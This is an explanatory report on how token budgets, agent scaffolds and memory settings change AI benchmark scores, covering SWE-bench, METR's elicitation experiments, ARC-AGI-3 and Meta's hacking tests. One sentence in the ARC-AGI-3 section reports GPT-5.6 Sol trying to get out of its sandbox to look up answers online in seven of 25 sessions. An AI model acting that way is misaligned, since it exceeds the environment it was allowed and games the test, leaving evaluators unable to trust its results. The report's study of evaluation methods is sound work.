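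HealthBench scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens for all six models. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and help little where feedback is weak. McFadyen and colleagues are more cautious and say the scaffold or the automatic grader may be responsible.

McFadyen and colleagues collected 61 sources for published results on the benchmarks they studied, and 42 of them gave no token limit. METR (2026) argues that if returns to spending don't level off, a score at one fixed level of spending is not a satisfactory measure, and that reporting how quickly the score rises with spending can be more useful.

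### One long run or several shorter ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten runs that each had a tenth of the tokens. At the largest budgets, splitting the tokens this way raised the average score on all five benchmarks. The average rose from 41.7 to 60.6 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent on SWE-Bench Pro, where splitting helped only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens. A software repair takes many steps, and a run that is too short can't finish them. Splitting also helped newer models less, and on FrontierMath the three newest models did better with one long run.

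The largest gain from splitting, from 50.1 to 78.4 per cent on HealthBench, is the least trustworthy. An automatic grader scored the answers, and its scores often differed widely from those of two stronger models. Pass@10 counts a success if any one of ten runs scores above a threshold, so a score that is too high can raise the result, while one that is too low often makes no difference. The paper's argument that errors in both directions cancel out therefore holds for an average but not for pass@10. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, far too few to explain the gain there.

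*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) worked out when an agent should stop and start again. The study used tasks with no known best answer, such as making a program run faster, and graded every submission. If one person makes n independent attempts at such a task and another makes m, the best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first person made it with probability n/(n + m). Elo ratings, which chess players use, convert these winning chances into points. Ten times as many attempts are worth exactly 400 points, whatever the task. An agent that gains less than this from a tenfold increase in tokens would do better to start again, while one that gains more is making good use of its earlier work.

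Researchers gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of fourteen problems. Several agents exceeded the 400-point rate at first, but at the largest budgets all four were below it in the pooled results, although they were still improving. On a packing puzzle, dividing 100 million tokens among three runs beat ten short runs by 355 points and a single long run by 264, equivalent to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons with the single run. A tester who gives a model a huge budget in a single run may still underestimate it.

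### How a token cap shortens a time horizon

AISI also measured how the token budget affects time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Testers estimate these times, run the model on every task, and fit a curve to its success rate against task length. AISI uses the length at which the curve falls to 80 per cent. For one recent model, this was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 4 hours with 50 million. For frontier models, the estimate rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

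The cap has this effect because longer tasks need more tokens. For each of 289 hacking and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens. It found that token use grew with the time a human would take, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. Suppose a one-hour task needs at least a million tokens and the need grows in proportion to time. A cap of 2.5 million tokens then gives a half-hour task five times what it needs, but makes any task over two and a half hours impossible, however able the model is. The fitted curve drops near that length, so the horizon reflects the cap.

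AISI chose the low cap deliberately, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, because it keeps results comparable over time and because the newest models succeed so often without it that AISI could not calculate a horizon. The same post shows that the minimum number of tokens needed to complete a long task can fall. With the 2.5-million cap, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

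These six tasks are also weak support for the highest estimates. The longest task in the suite was 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation unless AISI has since added longer ones. The human completion times are uncertain too. AISI puts one of its simulated network attacks at 14 hours of expert work in one publication and roughly 20 in another. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in human times could plausibly move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The sixfold rise from 40 minutes to 4 hours is more reliable than either figure, because an error that scaled all the human times equally would leave the ratio unchanged.

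The ratio may be somewhat too large. AISI gets its low-budget figures by counting how many of its longer runs had already succeeded at the smaller number of tokens. A model told at the start that it had only 2.5 million tokens might have worked faster and solved more.

The token cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving, because newer models gained more from the larger budget. For models released over the past year, AISI's fitted trend in time horizons is about 60 per cent steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five.

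### Which models and tasks benefit

Older models gained less from extra tokens. AISI says that until recently many models lost track of what they had done, recovered poorly from failures and struggled to plan far ahead, so extra tokens mostly prolonged a failed run. McFadyen and colleagues broke the results down by task and found that newer models solved harder tasks and were more consistent from run to run. In terms of the pass@k example, newer models have fewer tasks on which their chance of success is zero. Newer models used fewer tokens on some benchmarks but not on all.

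A large budget doesn't make up for this weakness. On *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026), a circuit design benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.75 with 11.2 million tokens per task, while the open-weight GLM-5.3 averaged 0.48 with 34.5 million. Whether first tests are falling further behind as models improve is disputed. Newer models benefited less than older ones from splitting their budget, which suggests that not every kind of gain is growing.

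METR's results on software tasks are the main evidence that longer runs don't always improve results. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier tests, and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. In February, METR (2026) raised the budget of Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 to 32 million tokens in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

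The age of the models cannot explain why METR and AISI disagree. McFadyen and colleagues found that Opus 4.5 was one of ten models still improving at 50 million tokens on AISI's hacking tasks. The idea that tokens help where a model can check its work also seems insufficient, since an agent can run and test ordinary software too. The remaining possible explanations are the tasks and the scaffolds, which differed between the two organisations.

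## Agent scaffolds and software tasks

A language model only writes text, so it needs a scaffold to fix a bug in a real program. A scaffold raised the share of real bug reports that GPT-4 solved in one set from almost none to one in eight. METR gained much less when it tried to improve a scaffold that already worked.

### How a scaffold works

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes an early scaffold for repairing software. The scaffold first sends the model a prompt that lists the available commands, shows a complete example of a successful repair and ends with the bug report. The model replies with brief reasoning and one command. The scaffold runs the command on a copy of the project, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model submits its work or the run has cost $4. If a reply contains no valid command,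 the scaffold sends an error message and asks again.

The model has access to earlier turns only through the record of them, so the scaffold has to manage the length of that record. SWE-agent keeps the last five outputs in full and reduces each earlier one to a single line.

In one of the bug reports, a user of SymPy, a mathematics library, said that the function kernS crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". In the kind of run Yang and colleagues saw most often, the model would start by copying the failing example into a new file and running it. The scaffold would return Python's error message, which showed that the function had used the variable kern before giving it a value. The model would then search the project for kernS, open the right file and read the function through a window of 100 lines. It would change a few lines so that the variable always had a value, run the example again, see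 no crash and submit. The benchmark would then run the project's own tests, which the model never sees. One checks that kernS now gives the right expression, and others check that the repair has broken nothing else.

Many of the errors in such a run have little to do with understanding the bug. In just over half of its runs, GPT-4 made at least one edit with a basic coding error, such as bad indentation. SWE-agent rejects these edits and shows the model the error, the code as it would have looked after the edit, and the original code. Without this check, GPT-4's score on a 300-task subset fell from 18 to 15 per cent.

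### GPT-4 on SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) collected 2,294 such tasks from 12 Python projects. The projects average 438,000 lines of code, far more than a model could read at once, so in the first tests a search program picked out files that shared words with the bug report. The model then had one chance to reply with a patch, a list of lines to remove and add in a strict format. The model could not open another file, run anything or correct a mistake.

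Under these conditions, GPT-4 solved none of the 574 tasks it tried. In almost half of all tasks, the search program had found none of the files that the human programmers changed in their fix. GPT-4 produced a usable patch for only 85 of its tasks, and 59 of those patches needed automatic repair first. When the researchers gave it exactly the files that the human fix had changed, it solved 10 tasks. Jimenez and colleagues presented these tests as the simplest possible baselines and suggested that others try agents.

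Several of the same researchers then built SWE-agent. By then they were using GPT-4 Turbo, a November 2023 snapshot, whereas the first tests had used a snapshot from June. The two have different weights, and METR thought OpenAI had probably built them on different base models. The scores also come from different sets of tasks. SWE-bench Lite, an official selection of 300 of the more self-contained tasks, is easier than the full set.

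| Set-up | GPT-4 snapshot | Tasks | Solved (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, files found by search | June 2023 | Random 574 | 0.00 |
| One reply, files from the human fix | June 2023 | Same 574 | 1.74 |
| One reply, files found by search | November 2023 | All 2,294 | 1.31 |
| SWE-agent | November 2023 | All 2,294 | 12.47 |
| One reply, files found by search | November 2023 | Lite (300) | 2.67 |
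| Command line only, no worked example | November 2023 | Lite (300) | 7.33 |
| Command line only, with worked example | November 2023 | Lite (300) | 11.00 |
| SWE-agent | November 2023 | Lite (300) | 18.00 |
| CodeR | November 2023 | Lite (300) | 28.33 |

The rise from 1.31 per cent with a single reply to 12.47 per cent with SWE-agent is the fairest measure of the gain, because the model snapshot and the tasks are the same. SWE-agent cost about twelve times as much per task as a single reply, so a dozen separate attempts might have produced some of the same gain. Jimenez and colleagues generated only one patch per task, so their results don't show whether this would have happened. But more attempts would not have helped much on tasks where the prompt left out the relevant files.

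On SWE-bench Lite, giving GPT-4 a command line with no special tools raised the number of tasks it solved from 8 to 22, and showing it one worked example raised that to 33. Adding SWE-agent's viewer, editor and search commands brought the total to 54.

*CodeR* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2024) solved 85 tasks with the same GPT-4 snapshot. It divides the work among five roles, each played by GPT-4 with its own instructions and commands. A manager chooses a plan, and the others reproduce the bug, locate it, edit the code and test the result. These steps follow a preset order, whereas SWE-agent lets the model choose each next step. To help locate the bug, CodeR also records which lines of code run during failing and passing tests, a standard software engineering technique.

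CodeR's gain over SWE-agent is too large to be chance, and it held when Chen and colleagues scored both systems' patches on their own machines, where each score fell by about one point. CodeR could spend up to $8 per task, twice SWE-agent's limit, but this probably explains little of the difference, since SWE-agent had submitted 93 per cent of its successful repairs before reaching its limit. Which part of CodeR helped is less clear. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, it solved 11 with its separate roles and fixed plans and 5 without them, but these numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect reliably.

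The recorded scores for this snapshot end in June 2024. Chen and colleagues also list scores for other scaffolds, including 26.33 per cent for Aider, without naming the model behind each score. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cited the range from 2.7 to 28.3 per cent as a reason to allow for outside improvements when assessing a model's risks.

### METR's experiment of March 2024

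METR wanted to know how large a safety margin testers should add for improvements that come after a test. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families, including programming puzzles, broken servers, two easy hacking exercises, expert science questions and rough numerical estimates. It had not used any of them while developing its agents. Each attempt could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point scores had levelled off.

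METR built four scaffolds, each more elaborate than the last. The first could run command-line instructions and Python code, and read the model's actions from plain text. The second used OpenAI's chat format and its built-in method for calling tools. The third added tools for browsing, editing files, viewing images and structured reasoning. The fourth generated eight possible actions at every step and took the one rated highest by another model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

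METR first kept the basic scaffold and changed the model. The raw GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, solved 5 ± 2 per cent of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, solved 30 ± 6 per cent. METR gives the improvement as 26 points, presumably from unrounded scores. This was about as much as it gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its most elaborate scaffold.

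METR then kept the June version and changed the scaffold. The most elaborate scaffold reached 38 per cent, again give or take 6, but the gain of 8 points was not statistically significant. If the two results were independent, the margin on their difference would be about 8.5 points, so the real gain could be anywhere from nothing to about 16 points. METR tentatively concluded that once a developer has trained a model competently to act as an agent, others can't easily make it dramatically more capable.

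Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain toolkit, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model. The LangChain version did worse even with METR's own code for running commands, and performed very poorly without it. Yang and colleagues found that a single tool could also lower a model's score. GPT-4 scored 12.0 per cent on Lite with a search command that showed one result at a time, compared with 15.7 per cent with no special search command, because it tended to look through every result and use up its budget. A tester who uses a popular scaffold may therefore underestimate a model by more than a tester who writes a short loop.

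METR gave reasons its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because it chose tasks at a difficulty that would show differences between these agents. For some task families, it first ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent solved something. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so better prompting might have produced some of the 26-point gain it credited to OpenAI's training.

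Other features of METR's study may have led it to understate the gains from elicitation. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, where there would be more room for easy improvements because OpenAI had probably optimised less for them. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one method and no access to the weights. METR also left out obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations. Finally, it put most of its effort into the GPT-4 agents. Better GPT-3.5 agents would have narrowed the gap between the two models, making the gains from elicitation look larger by comparison.

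### Acting at all and acting better

METR's scaffold work started with a basic agent that could already run commands and read the results. GPT-4 could do neither in the first SWE-bench tests, so the first step on SWE-bench was to let a capable model act. METR's later steps improved a loop of commands and results that already worked.

A loop isn't enough either. The raw GPT-4 had the same tools and turns as the June version but showed little ability to use them. An agent needs both a way to act and training to act sensibly, and adding whichever is missing brings a large gain.

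The step from a bare command line to SWE-agent is the closest match to METR's experiment. It added 7 points on Lite, about the same as METR's 8. CodeR's further 10 points fit this account less well, since SWE-agent's loop already worked. The most likely reason is that Chen and colleagues wrote their plans for one kind of job, while METR's tools had to work across 12 task families, with about 60 per cent of the weight on question answering and reasoning. If so, METR's result is a poor guide to what a determined group could achieve on one dangerous task, and CodeR's is probably a better one.

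### Minimal and elaborate scaffolds since 2025

Most later comparisons use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 after professional developers removed those with vague bug reports or unfair tests. The change of tasks alone roughly doubled GPT-4o's score with the best public scaffold, from 16 per cent on the original benchmark to 33.2 per cent on Verified. Neither score belongs in the GPT-4 series above, because GPT-4o is a different model.

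In June 2025 the scaffold still mattered a great deal for some models. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, put the benefit of a good scaffold at up to 20 per cent, though their examples vary widely. Claude 3.7 rose from 62.3 to 70.2 per cent with a custom scaffold. DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33 per cent with Brand and Denain's tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6 per cent with a scaffold called Agentless. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to call their tools correctly, which ended the run, and METR would count such a failure as spurious. The 25-point gap may therefore be due more to a mismatch between model and tools than to the quality of Agentless.

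A month later the SWE-bench team released mini-SWE-agent, a loop of about 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line. With Claude Sonnet 4 it solved 65 per cent of SWE-bench Verified. The software company Bloop reached 71 per cent with the same model. In its best set-up, described in *Scoring 71% on SWE-bench Verified in half the steps*, Bloop removed its custom tools and kept only two tools, both of which Anthropic had trained the model to use.

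This suggests that simple scaffolds caught up because developers have trained their models to work with a command line since 2024, when Yang and colleagues had to design commands around GPT-4's weaknesses. Models now learn in training much of what SWE-agent supplied. However, the remaining 6-point difference is larger than it looks, because it means Bloop's agent removed about a sixth of mini-SWE-agent's failures. CodeR removed about a fifth of the failures that GPT-4 had with a bare command line. Simple changes to the loop can still help. According to SWE-bench (2025), mini-SWE-agent scored higher when it switched at random between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 from turn to turn than with either model alone.

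METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared its own general scaffolds with the developers' products. Codex here is OpenAI's coding scaffold, not the 2021 model of the same name. METR recalculated the models' time horizons on many random resamples of its results. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's plain loop in 50.7 per cent of the resamples, so neither was clearly better. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5 per cent. Triframe has copies of the model advise on strategy, propose actions and rate them before each step. In both cases METR used whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better.

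The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. METR thought minor changes, such as a prompt telling the model not to give up early, could make both products moderately better. It tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI trained specially for Codex, but doubted this version would more than double the time horizon.

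By September 2026, scores on Verified were so high that a better scaffold could barely raise them. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.00 per cent, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.40 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.20, all with mini-SWE-agent. The models may have memorised some of the answers. In February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) had called the benchmark increasingly contaminated. Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of its tasks were flawed, for example because the tests require something that is not in the bug report. Unless that estimate was too high, a model that solves 97 per cent must be passing some of the flawed tasks, possibly because it saw the original fixes in training.

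Even the standard scaffolds have changed. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the first and second versions of mini-SWE-agent may not be comparable, because the second uses the models' built-in tool calling. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026. If a score rises after either change, the new scaffold may account for part of the increase.

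Larger differences appear on SWE-bench Pro, the harder benchmark that OpenAI now recommends. MPT Solutions' *The model doesn't matter, the harness does* relays scores for Claude Opus 4.5 in four scaffolds, ranging from 45.9 per cent in a standardised scaffold to 55.4 per cent in Claude Code. The title overstates the importance of a 9.5-point spread, and the comparison isn't tightly controlled. The same article also gives Opus 4.5 a score of 52.0 per cent with what it calls Anthropic's own framework. If that is also Claude Code, two reports of the same combination differ by 3.4 points, and some of the spread between scaffolds could come from differences in how each group ran the test.

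## Memory settings and the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games

A scaffold also controls how much a model can read of its earlier work. In July 2026, OpenAI changed two such settings for its model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's score on a set of puzzle games almost tripled. The games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test how well AI models learn something unfamiliar.

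### Games without instructions

Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. They can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody tells them what the keys do or how to win. In the game cd82, one key rotates a container, another dips it in paint, and the player has to work out that the aim is to reproduce a target pattern. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels build on rules from earlier ones.

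The score depends on how few moves a model needs compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's technical report, sets a human baseline for each level from ten members of the public who tried the game. A model's score for a level is the baseline number of moves divided by the model's number, squared. With a baseline of 10 moves, a model that takes 20 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score nothing. The second level counts twice as much as the first, the third three times as much, and so on, so a model that finishes only the first level of a six-level game can score at most 1/21, or just under 5 per cent. Only moves in the game count, so a model loses no points for thinking longer or for trying out a thousand moves in a simulator it has written.

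ARC Prize tests every developer's models with the same minimal scaffold. It tells each model that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and that the next turn will include its whole reply. The models have no tools, so they can't run code or save files. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the first tests, at 0.5 per cent.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol forgot

GPT-5.6 Sol had completed the video game Pokémon FireRed, but with ARC Prize's scaffold it scored only 13.3 per cent on the 25 public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffold. Like other reasoning models, Sol writes private reasoning before its visible reply, but the scaffold discarded that reasoning after every move and kept only the reply. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

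Suppose a model is five moves into cd82. It reasons that the last key turned the container, rejects the idea that the game is about pouring sand because nothing fell, and plans to turn the container twice more and then dip it. Its visible reply is a short note and the name of a key. The scaffold presses the key, deletes the reasoning and sends back the earlier grids, the notes and the new grid. The model can now read what it did but has little record of why. It has to compare the grids again, reconsider the idea about sand and make a new plan, and it will again carry out only one move before its reasoning is deleted. If it settles on a different theory this time, the two moves belong to different plans and may not test either theory properly.

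Dropping old messages makes this worse. A grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record has room for about 40 grids. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human baseline of 17,135 moves across the public games, or nearly 700 per game. Well before the end of a typical game, the model has lost the early moves that revealed what each key does, so it can't use them to work out the rules again.

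OpenAI ran the games again, this time keeping Sol's reasoning from turn to turn and compacting old messages into summaries instead of deleting them. Sol's score on the public games rose to 38.3 per cent, compared with OpenAI's estimate of 48 per cent for the average human tester. Sol also used a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. Longer runs improve scores by using more computation, but this change improved the score while using less, so the earlier, lower score reflects a fault in the test more than a lack of resources. OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the two settings, so it is unclear which mattered more.

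The result also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis by ARC Prize. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning traces from the two models, which had scored under half a per cent, and attributed the low scores to the models' reasoning. In one game about reflections, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but then compared the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi. A model that keeps losing its reasoning might well behave like this. Opus 4.7 more often settled on one wrong theory and stuck to it, which is harder to explain by forgetting. OpenAI gave new scores only for Sol, so it is unclear how much better GPT-5.5 would have done.

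Han and colleagues at MIT tested Sol on the same games, adding to the official scaffold one step at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the scaffold | Score of GPT-5.6 Sol (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Official scaffold, grids as text | 13.33 |
| Grids as images | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.66 |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82 |
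| Two files for notes, with advice on using them | 70.05 |
| Every past image stored for the model to look up | 94.10 |
| Exact colour values for chosen pixels | 99.00 |

Better memory accounts for much of this rise. The continuous conversation added 14 points and the stored images another 24. When Han and colleagues put text grids back into the finished scaffold, the score stayed about the same, so the first step may not be a gain from vision, although it looks like one. An image takes roughly 308 tokens and a text grid about 4,000, so images may have helped partly by letting more of the game fit into the record. The steps of four or five points could be due to chance.

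### GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses the developer's features to keep private reasoning between turns and compact long conversations. These tests used the semi-private set, 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish but has to send to developers' servers during a test. The table shows the score and cost of each run at each reasoning level, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

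| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 per cent, $26,098 | 98.6 per cent, $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3 per cent, $37,317 | 98.4 per cent, $18,147 |
| High | 54.8 per cent, $40,705 | 99.9 per cent, $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6 per cent, $48,090 | 98.4 per cent, $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5 per cent, $38,166 | 98.0 per cent, $21,298 |
| None | 35.2 per cent, $49,791 | 96.7 per cent, $23,457 |

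The headline scores of 62.7 and 99.9 per cent come from different effort settings. When runs at the same setting are compared, keeping the reasoning raises the score by 36 points at max effort and by about 80 at low. The runs that kept the reasoning were also cheaper at every setting.

How much Astra could think before each move, which the effort setting controls, affected its performance heavily when it lacked its earlier reasoning but hardly at all when it had it. Oddly, in the Standard column, the model did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with no private reasoning has to do any working in its visible reply, which the scaffold keeps.

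ARC Prize published both columns together, so Astra's higher score was not discovered months after the lower one. But the Astra result is better evidence than the Sol result of what a memory setting can do, because ARC Prize ran the tests itself, on games that scaffold designers could not study in advance.

### Claude Opus 5 with a computer

Outsiders produced the most striking gains, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the model's official score on the semi-private games as 30.16 per cent, the highest at the time. In August, the developer Jeremy Berman ran Opus 5 in Claude Code with a command for making moves and a log file of everything that had happened. He wrote no elaborate prompt or benchmark-specific code. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), Opus 5 won 24 of the 25 public games and scored 96.2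 per cent, or 99.3 per cent with two tries at each game. The run cost $540. The model wrote 269 programs, including code to read the grid in all 25 games and working simulators of nine.

The news report describes a jump from 30 to 96, but the two scores come from different sets of games. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's per-game results that Opus 5 had scored 40.68 per cent on the public games with the official scaffold. The gain on the public games is therefore about 56 points, ten fewer than the reported scores imply. According to the technical report, the public games are easier than the private ones. ARC Prize's current testing policy describes them as harder, but both Opus 5 and Sol scored higher on them with the official scaffold. Familiarity could also contribute to the higher public scores, because anyone has been able to train on the public games since their release.

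The remaining 56 points reflect more than memory. Berman's log kept the whole history available, but Opus 5 could also run code, which the official scaffold doesn't allow. A program that simulates the game lets a model plan hundreds of moves without making any in the game itself. Allowing code seems closer to giving the model a resource than to fixing a fault in the test.

Several groups reached similar scores with Opus 5. Han and colleagues got 100 per cent with their image-based scaffold. NVIDIA also got 100 per cent, using an agent first built for software engineering that received the grids only as text. It warned readers not to treat the rise from 30 per cent as a measure of its system's contribution, because the effort setting and much else had changed too. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is less careful and compares its public-set result directly with the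 official 30.16 per cent. Kai, the AI assistant of the writer Daniel Miessler, reran Berman's set-up on three games and won two, as described in its post *I Played ARC-AGI-3 With My Own Method* (2026).

Other models gained less from a coding scaffold. Berman also ran Sol in OpenAI's Codex, where it scored 73.7 per cent with about three times as many moves as Opus 5. In seven of 25 sessions, Sol tried to get out of its sandbox to look for answers online, though the sandbox had no internet connection. In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a score of 57.4 per cent for Sol in Codex at the same effort setting and on the same games. The 16-point difference shows how much details affect the score, even when both set-ups look like an ordinary coding scaffold.

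Zeng and colleagues' own scaffold raised Sol to 91.8 per cent at that setting. It has the model write its understanding of the game as a program, check the program against every past move, and use it to plan. If a move doesn't turn out as predicted, the scaffold stops the plan and reports the mismatch to the model. On the ten hardest games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 per cent with this scaffold and 58.8 per cent when it had to record its understanding in prose. This suggests that performance can depend on the form in which a model records what it has learned, as well as on how much it records.

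### A neutral scaffold or the developer's own

ARC Prize withholds these aids because it wants to know how well a model handles a problem that nobody prepared it for, and a score achieved with a scaffold written for the benchmark partly reflects the skill of the person who wrote the scaffold. The people who set the human baseline had no instructions or external tools either. Using a single scaffold also lets readers compare models from different companies. When OpenAI published its higher score for Sol, ARC Prize replied that official results use a standardised approach without provider-specific settings, The Decoder reported. According to the same article, there is also a narrower dispute about whether ARC Prize had tested through an older type of interface that lacked some features.

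OpenAI argues that the official test used Sol in a way few customers would choose. The company trains its models with their reasoning kept in the conversation, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. In its view, a test that removes the reasoning is a poor measure of what people can do with the product.

The two positions are closer than they seemed during the dispute. According to the blog Noqta, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet distinguished between scaffolds "custom-made to solve the benchmark", which official scores exclude, and general settings open to every customer, which they can include. Retained reasoning and compaction are general settings, so official scores can include them. The technical report had predicted that the best general ideas from scaffolds would move into developers' own services, as chain of thought did. Since the Astra tests, ARC Prize has reported both kinds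 of score and labelled them separately.

OpenAI has the better argument about how to judge what a released model can do, because users are free to turn the settings on. Its own result still needs care when used to compare companies' models. According to The Decoder's headline, OpenAI claimed that Sol beat Opus 5, but Sol's 38.3 per cent came from the public games, where Opus 5 had scored 40.68 per cent with the official scaffold and none of OpenAI's settings. ARC Prize's scaffold also handicaps some models more than others. On the public games, Opus 5 scored three times as high as Sol with that scaffold, while the two finished one point apart with Han and colleagues' scaffold, although most differences would be hard to see in scores that close to the maximum.

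### Whether the gains carry over to new games

A scaffold that works well on the 25 published games may suit only those games. Before the benchmark's release, ARC Prize tested this by hiring researchers to build scaffolds with access to only three games. It then ran the scaffolds on the full public set. With one scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0 on another game, BP35.

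*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that results on games the designers have seen do not transfer to unseen ones. The example supports only the weaker claim that they do not always transfer, because the scaffold helped greatly on TR87, which was not among the three games the researchers had worked with, but did nothing for another new game. The example also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and play through the official interface, and that its score of zero on TR87 was far below what it could do.

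A larger experiment, reported in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026), measured how much of the gain from tuning a scaffold carries over to other games. Models wrote their own scaffolds, played five development games with them, and revised the code twice based on the results. The researchers then tested every version on 20 other public games. Across 27 runs, the two revisions raised the average score by 8.42 points on the development games but by only 2.80 on the unseen games (95 per cent interval −1.44 to 7.35). Scores on the unseen games rose in 15 runs and fell in 12.

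About two thirds of the apparent improvement thus did not carry over, and the rest could be chance. However, the experiment tested only whether the revisions helped, not whether having a scaffold does. It also allowed only two rounds, with no human guidance. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran the same finished scaffold ten times, its scores had a standard deviation of about four points, so a study of this size could easily miss a modest real gain. They found that human-guided scaffolds did far better. Tycho, which they developed with a colleague, scored 100 per cent with Opus 5, while the scaffolds Opus 5 built for itself averaged 39.95 on the 20 unseen games. But the three had used the full public set to choose between versions of Tycho, so its score doesn't show how well it would do on unseen games.

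Scaffolds can avoid the problem by adapting during the game. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) let models write and revise their own tools and instructions as they played. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on the public games from 43.3 to 77.5 per cent, and that of GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, from 21.1 to 38.2 per cent. Memory settings are similarly general because they store whatever the model learns and contain no strategy for any game. Astra's results on the semi-private games are good evidence that memory settings transfer.

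The near-perfect scores with Opus 5 lack that support. NVIDIA says its result covers only the public set. ARC Prize has released a scaffold that scores 100 per cent on that set by replaying human moves, which shows that a score there can prove little.

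## Scaffolds and hacking tests

In April 2024, Meta published a set of hacking tests and concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence. Two months later, researchers at Google gave GPT-4 Turbo tools and several attempts, and its score on one of those tests rose from 0.05 in Meta's testing to 1.00, the maximum. Low scores matter more on hacking tests than on puzzle games because developers cite them when they release a model. Meta used the same tests to assess Llama 3, its family of open-weight models, and reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that Llama 3 did no better than ordinary security tools.

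### One reply, no reasoning and no tools

In Meta's tests in *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), the model gets a program of about 100 lines with a security flaw and has to supply an input that exploits the flaw. Software generates most of the programs at random, so a model can't have memorised the answers, and stores a working solution to each one to prove that the task is possible. In the buffer overflow tests, the program copies its input into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fits. An input that overwrites the neighbouring data earns half a mark, and one that also leaves the right value there earns a full mark.

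The model saw the whole program and had to reply immediately, in a machine-readable format with a single field for the answer. It could not write out its reasoning, run the program, use code for calculations or find out that an attempt had failed. Bhatt and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo because the original GPT-4 did not support that format. They sent each task several times and averaged the scores instead of keeping the best one. Most models scored zero on the buffer overflow tests.

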